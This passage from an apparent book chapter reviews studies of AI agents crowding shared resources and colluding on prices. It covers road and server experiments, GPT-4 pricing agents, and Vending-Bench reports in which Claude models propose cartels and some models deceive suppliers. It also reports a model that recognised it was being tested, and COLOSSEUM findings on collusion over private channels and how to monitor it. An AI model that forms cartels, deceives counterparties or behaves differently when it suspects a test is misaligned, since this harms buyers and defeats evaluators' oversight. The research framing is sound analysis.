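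Such cooperation also broke down easily when groups included different models. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, replaced one of the copies, groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Agents may cooperate more when told they are similar. When Kundu and colleagues gave agents a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%. The effect was much weaker with more than two players. Some models responded even to scores that were random noise, so a partner might exploit them by giving a false score.

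### Two roads and one warning

Similar agents are at a disadvantage when they have to spread out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 commuters choosing between two identical roads. A road that carries *n* of the *N* commuters takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each commuter was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini that saw its own last five trips and the morning's traffic message. The researchers ran ten populations with each type of message, for 60 rounds.

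When agents received no message, almost all of them changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth and the average trip took 96 minutes. Reporting the previous day's travel times on both roads cut the average to 71 minutes, and a tip that named the emptier road cut it to 64. If each agent had chosen a road by a fair coin flip, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road and might congest it. The average rose to 95 minutes, with about 96% of the agents on the same road. Most of them seem to have expected the others to take the tip, so they stayed where they were. The recommended road remained nearly empty, and the next morning's message recommended it again.

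When 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. Hardly any agents switched, and none of the ten populations escaped the congestion when the researchers continued to round 100. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip only to 86 minutes.

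Almost every agent could have helped both its own user and everyone else by switching, as with the hundred assistants and the two restaurants, but unlike in the pot game.

The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 where 5 agents got the tip and warning and the rest got travel times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody was warned and 95 when everybody was.

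The warning had a much smaller effect in the same direction on other models, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither locked onto one road, and both already tended to avoid the recommended road before the warning. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini's average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road with the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes. Without reasoning, it didn't lock onto one road under either message.

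People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants for twelve rooms of 20 and offered a bonus for short trips. Trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people regularly took the emptier road and others regularly avoided it, which may have helped balance the roads. Another 240 people shared rooms with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip and warning.

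| Agents among the 20 commuters | Average for human seats (minutes) | Average for agent seats (minutes) | Room average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

When 15 of the players were agents, people took the road the agents avoided about nine times out of ten. They didn't need to understand the agents to do this, and may have kept to the road that had been quick. Their guesses about the share of AI players averaged between 63% and 69% whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

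The room average does not show who was worse off because of the congestion. People without assistants gained in this game, although the concern in Chapter 14 is that they will fall behind. Anyone who had delegated the commute to an agent would have lost. The all-human and all-agent rooms were run separately from the mixed ones, so the first and last rows are only rough comparisons.

### Nine jobs and two servers

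Agents can also crowd onto the same resource without a warning about what others will do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice of two simulated servers. The larger server had broken down and recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable. In a controlled test with two models, no agent tried the larger server unless the instructions explained that it could recover.

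The researchers then showed the agents a record of a successful request at the larger server. Nine jobs remained with one round left, and the larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller for two. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and that explanation, all nine agents chose the larger server, so the servers completed six jobs instead of the eight they had room for. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success at the larger server, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to the smaller one.

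In a later comparison of five models, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also sent nearly every job to the larger server and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with probability 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. In a separate test, telling Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem.

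Ezaki and colleagues added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the agents in a group had different numbers, Sol's completed jobs rose from 6 to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5 to 7.25. When they all had the same number, Sol completed 5.1 jobs and Gemini 5.5. The total share of requests to each server was almost identical in the two cases, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices.

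Giving each agent its own number is close to giving it its own coin to flip, as theory suggests, but Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and Luna made almost no use of them. When a rule told each agent which server to choose for its number, Claude Haiku 5.5 did spread its requests and completed about 7.5 jobs. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had another round to finish.

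### Scarcity and more capable agents

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource with room for one to six of them. Populations that combined different models with trial-and-error learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less often when it was above that.

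The paper's title overstates the evidence. The models were very small, at 124 to 410 million parameters, and only predicted the next number in a series, while separate code handled the learning. The simplest agents also had an advantage, because Johnson set their chance of requesting the resource to match its capacity.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used commercial models in a similar game, based on a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too full. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while random choice would do so in 31.25%. However, the agents' personality prompts also affected the results. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overloaded the bar 25% of the time and optimists 89%. The mix of personalities may have differed between the larger and smaller models,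 so the comparison can't show that size caused the difference.

### Limits of the designs

The researchers set the payoffs in all these games. A real assistant must first work out what its user wants, and the user may care about other people too. The defection that Tewolde and colleagues found is good evidence of what current models do when told that only their own points count, but much weaker evidence of what an assistant would do for a user who has asked for a restaurant table near a friend's house.

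Most of the capacity experiments also used many copies of one model. That is realistic if most people choose from a few popular assistants, but those assistants would still have different memories and instructions. Ezaki and colleagues have not yet tested whether a mixture of models would spread out better on the two roads.

The numbers depend on wording. One rephrasing of the traffic warning gave an average of 83 minutes instead of 95. Every prompt in that study told agents to think about how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other. Results also varied between batches with identical prompts. Before seeing the record of success, GPT-6 Luna chose the larger server 27% of the time in one batch and 52% in another. The experiments are better evidence of what can cause crowding than of how much to expect, which fits the chapter's doubts about laboratory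 studies.

Finally, nobody in these experiments had left a decision to an assistant and then experienced the result. A commuter who lost half an hour every morning would probably notice and take the other road, but someone whose computing job missed its deadline on a full server might never learn that the other server was idle.

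## Collusion and overload in simulated markets and real services

Like the owner of that late computing job, buyers are often badly informed. They see a price but don't know what it would have been if the sellers had competed harder. In a simulated market, the researcher knows that price because the simulation's rules fix how buyers respond to prices.

Prices can stay high because someone told the sellers' software to coordinate, because the software proposed an agreement unprompted, or because each program kept its own price high without an agreement. Competition law mainly targets cartels, in which sellers agree to keep prices high, so it is hardest to apply to the third case.

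### High prices without an agreement

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that pricing programs that learn by trial and error can reach high prices without communicating. The programs punished a rival's price cut for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them, so many economists doubted that real sellers would use them.

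Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and chose a price. It couldn't send messages to its rival, and nobody told it that the rival was a computer. Its instructions were to maximise its user's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

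Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms competing for a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions, which few sellers would think harmful. One repeated that profit came first and warned against anything that might undermine it. Profits were then close to a monopolist's, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. The other reminded the agent that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, and the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

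The problem persists with newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72.

The agents' notes partly explain their prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers went back to an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Each change is only about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up, so fear of a price war is probably not the only cause.

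There is less evidence that the agents punished each other. With the first instruction, a 10-cent price cut by one firm was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, and with the second instruction the response was even smaller. Both responses are far milder than the grim trigger. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, for any high prices that learning programs produce without human design. If collusion requires a threat that makes undercutting unprofitable, their agents may only have been cautious. When the researchers paired an agent given the first instruction with one given the second, the agent that was reminded about undercutting earned more. A seller who experimented with instructions might discover this, and prices might then fall.

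Buyers pay the same whether or not sellers intend to collude, but a seller who wants to stay within the law can't rely on a model's assurance that it won't lead them to collude. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would, and it answered that it would not. Every seller in a market could get that answer and still end up with high prices.

### Agents that propose a cartel

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, gives models a simulated vending machine and $500, then ranks them by their bank balance after a simulated year. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location.

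In February 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals. According to a summary by Claude World, it recruited all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Its task was to make money, and it came up with the idea of a cartel itself.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. When it refused, it seemed worried about a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five runs, in one case after calling price fixing unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation". By September, Andon Labs had found three new models that did not collude, although all three deceived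 their suppliers (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). They had competed in only four Arena games, so this may not be a lasting improvement.

We also can't infer what customers paid from a proposal to fix prices, because agents may break the agreement. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined several pricing schemes and then broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. Breaking a price agreement cheats the other sellers, but customers may well pay less for their drinks as a result.

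The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which cartels also formed. Models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices without being told to collude. However, the prompt described each agent as a pure execution algorithm with the single goal of maximising profit, which may have discouraged the agents from considering whether the agreement was legal.

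Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it was in a simulation and recalled details from the benchmark's own paper. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that complaining customers were test questions. Such an agent might avoid a cartel because it expects an examiner to be watching, or join one because it thinks no real customer will pay the higher prices. In either case, the test is a poor guide to how the agent would behave in a real shop.

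### A private channel inside a team

Agents can also collude within a team that is supposed to share one goal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated teams that assign software tickets, schedule meetings or move hospital patients. They gave two members of a team a private channel and measured whether the pair came closer than their teammates to the best result each agent could have achieved given everyone else's choices. They compared this with the same team without a private channel.

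When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage grew for 15 of 19 models, compared with 11 of 19 without that instruction. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still grow by chance for about half the models. It would grow for 11 or more about one time in three, and for 15 or more about one time in a hundred. The results are therefore good evidence that models collude when instructed, but very weak evidence that they collude without being told to.

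The messages showed a similar pattern. Another language model rated them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Compared with teams that had no private channel, ratings rose by at least one point for 15 models with the instruction and for only two without it. Nakamura and colleagues give one message as an example of unprompted collusion. In it, an agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which looks like ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

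The instructed teams give better evidence of what makes collusion succeed. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but often didn't act on those plans, so monitoring only messages will raise false alarms, and monitoring only actions will miss failed attempts. Auditing the private channel reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims before others relied on them.

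### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. German petrol stations must report price changes to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed price records. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but the researchers didn't know which stations used it. They treated a station as an adopter if the number of its daily price changes, the size of those changes and its speed of response to rivals shifted abruptly at about the same time.

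A station may buy software because its market is already changing, which would make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Assad and her co-authors therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since head office usually makes such decisions for reasons unrelated to a single station's local market.

They compared margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. Stations without a local competitor gained nothing from the software. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did, according to the 2020 working paper. The published version kept the same pattern. The increase began about a year after both had adopted. If the software had just been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

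The margin is a small part of the pump price, so drivers paid far less than 28% more. The researchers inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software, so they will have misclassified some. They also couldn't see the programs' rules, or tell whether the year's delay came from programs learning to avoid competition or from managers changing the settings. Such software also isn't an AI assistant, because it sets prices for a firm, takes no requests in ordinary language and has no wider task to plan.

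That difference may shrink, since Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI for pricing. Some effects could also benefit buyers. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that landlords' pricing software makes rents follow the market more closely and can lower them in a downturn. Better forecasts may even tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand.

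### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September.

They traced the fall to a large sale of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000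 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Each program was useful to its owner. The fund wanted protection against falling prices, and the traders wanted to avoid holding too much of a falling asset. The collective harm came from how the programs reacted to one another, as in a runaway process. Besides automation, the regulators cited market worries about Greek debt that day and a person's decision to run the program without a price limit. A later study of the same trades by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to it, and he pleaded guilty to related offences in 2016.

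An existing safeguard automatically paused trading on the futures exchange for five seconds. It seems to have worked, since prices began to recover when trading resumed. This supports Chapter 14's proposal for circuit breakers, which may give people and programs time to respond, although many individual shares continued to fall after the pause. Regulators then added halts for single shares, but hundreds of overlapping halts can cause confusion. On 24 August 2015 these rules stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, and critics argued that the halts made it harder to establish fair prices for funds that held the shares.

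### Tickets and preprints

Ticket-buying software is one of Chapter 14's examples. In *Obstructed View* (2016), New York's attorney general described a broker whose software bought 1,012 tickets to a single U2 concert within a minute, despite the seller's announced limit of four per customer.

The software helped the broker but didn't create the shortage, because a hall has a fixed number of seats and popular concerts often charge less than many fans would pay. Touts made money from this long before they had computers. Software sped up the competition for tickets and shut out almost everyone who bought by hand. If every fan had an assistant that tried to buy in the first second, the broker's advantage would mostly disappear, but the website would face far more traffic and the hall would still have the same number of seats.

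Since 2016, US law has prohibited people from using software to get round ticket limits. Lawmakers could define the offence, which by the chapter's reasoning should have made the problem fairly straightforward to address. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, brought its first cases only in January 2021, against three New York brokers. The penalties came to $31 million, of which the brokers had to pay about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. With no cases for more than four years, the law can't have deterred many brokers, and the chapter's condition that penalties make defection unprofitable was probably not met.

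arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before journals review them, has a newer problem of volume. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and said that moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope.

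This resembles a collective action problem. A researcher who uses AI to write an extra paper gains a line on their CV, while most of the extra work falls on the volunteers who check submissions and the readers who search through them. The timing fits that explanation, but the total doesn't show how many of the extra papers depended on AI. Some may be good papers that researchers previously lacked the time to write, so the doubling may be partly a benefit.

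Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, *Times Higher Education* reported the following month. The cap didn't reduce the total, but it may have slowed the growth. One month is too short to tell, and nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without the cap. The cap leaves most researchers unaffected, because few people submit three papers a month. If the growth comes from many people each writing one more paper, as with the honest restaurant bookings in the announcement of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a limit on the heaviest users will do little to slow it.

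### Assistants in real use

The programs in these cases priced fuel, traded futures or bought tickets, and the arXiv figures don't show which tools researchers used. Evidence from people's own assistants is different. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies, published up to September 2026, of assistants that serve one person but end up involving others. For instance, an assistant may reveal one user's stored data to someone who shares the account, or mistake a visitor's remark for an instruction from its owner.

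These failures to keep people apart can happen with only one assistant, so they offer little guidance on what Rita's assistant would do when it bargains with Robert's. Chen and colleagues also left out studies of agents that deal only with other agents, and included only studies that connected the involvement of other people with some risk. Their collection therefore can't show how often assistants cause trouble or help people cooperate.

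Futurism reports on a trial in which two agents worked among real people in a newspaper's offices. One agent ran a vending kiosk and the other acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The trial shows that putting a second agent in charge is not necessarily a safeguard. It did not test bargaining between agents acting for different users, because both agents worked for the same business.

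Observation can reveal things that a short experiment would miss. The German margins took about a year to rise, so a trial of a few months would probably have found nothing. Real brokers also look for ways round a new rule, which agents in a fixed simulation may be unable to do. Observing real services also shows who bears the cost, including drivers who have never heard of pricing software.

It is hard to tell how much of that harm is due to automation. People often adopt a tool because their circumstances are already changing, and services rarely record whether a person or a program made a request. The German study came closest to isolating the effect because some stations adopted the software and others didn't, and head offices made many of those decisions. arXiv offers no similar comparison because it is a single service and introduced its cap for everyone on the same day. A booking service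 could learn more by opening to assistants in some towns before others and asking each assistant to identify itself when it makes a reservation.
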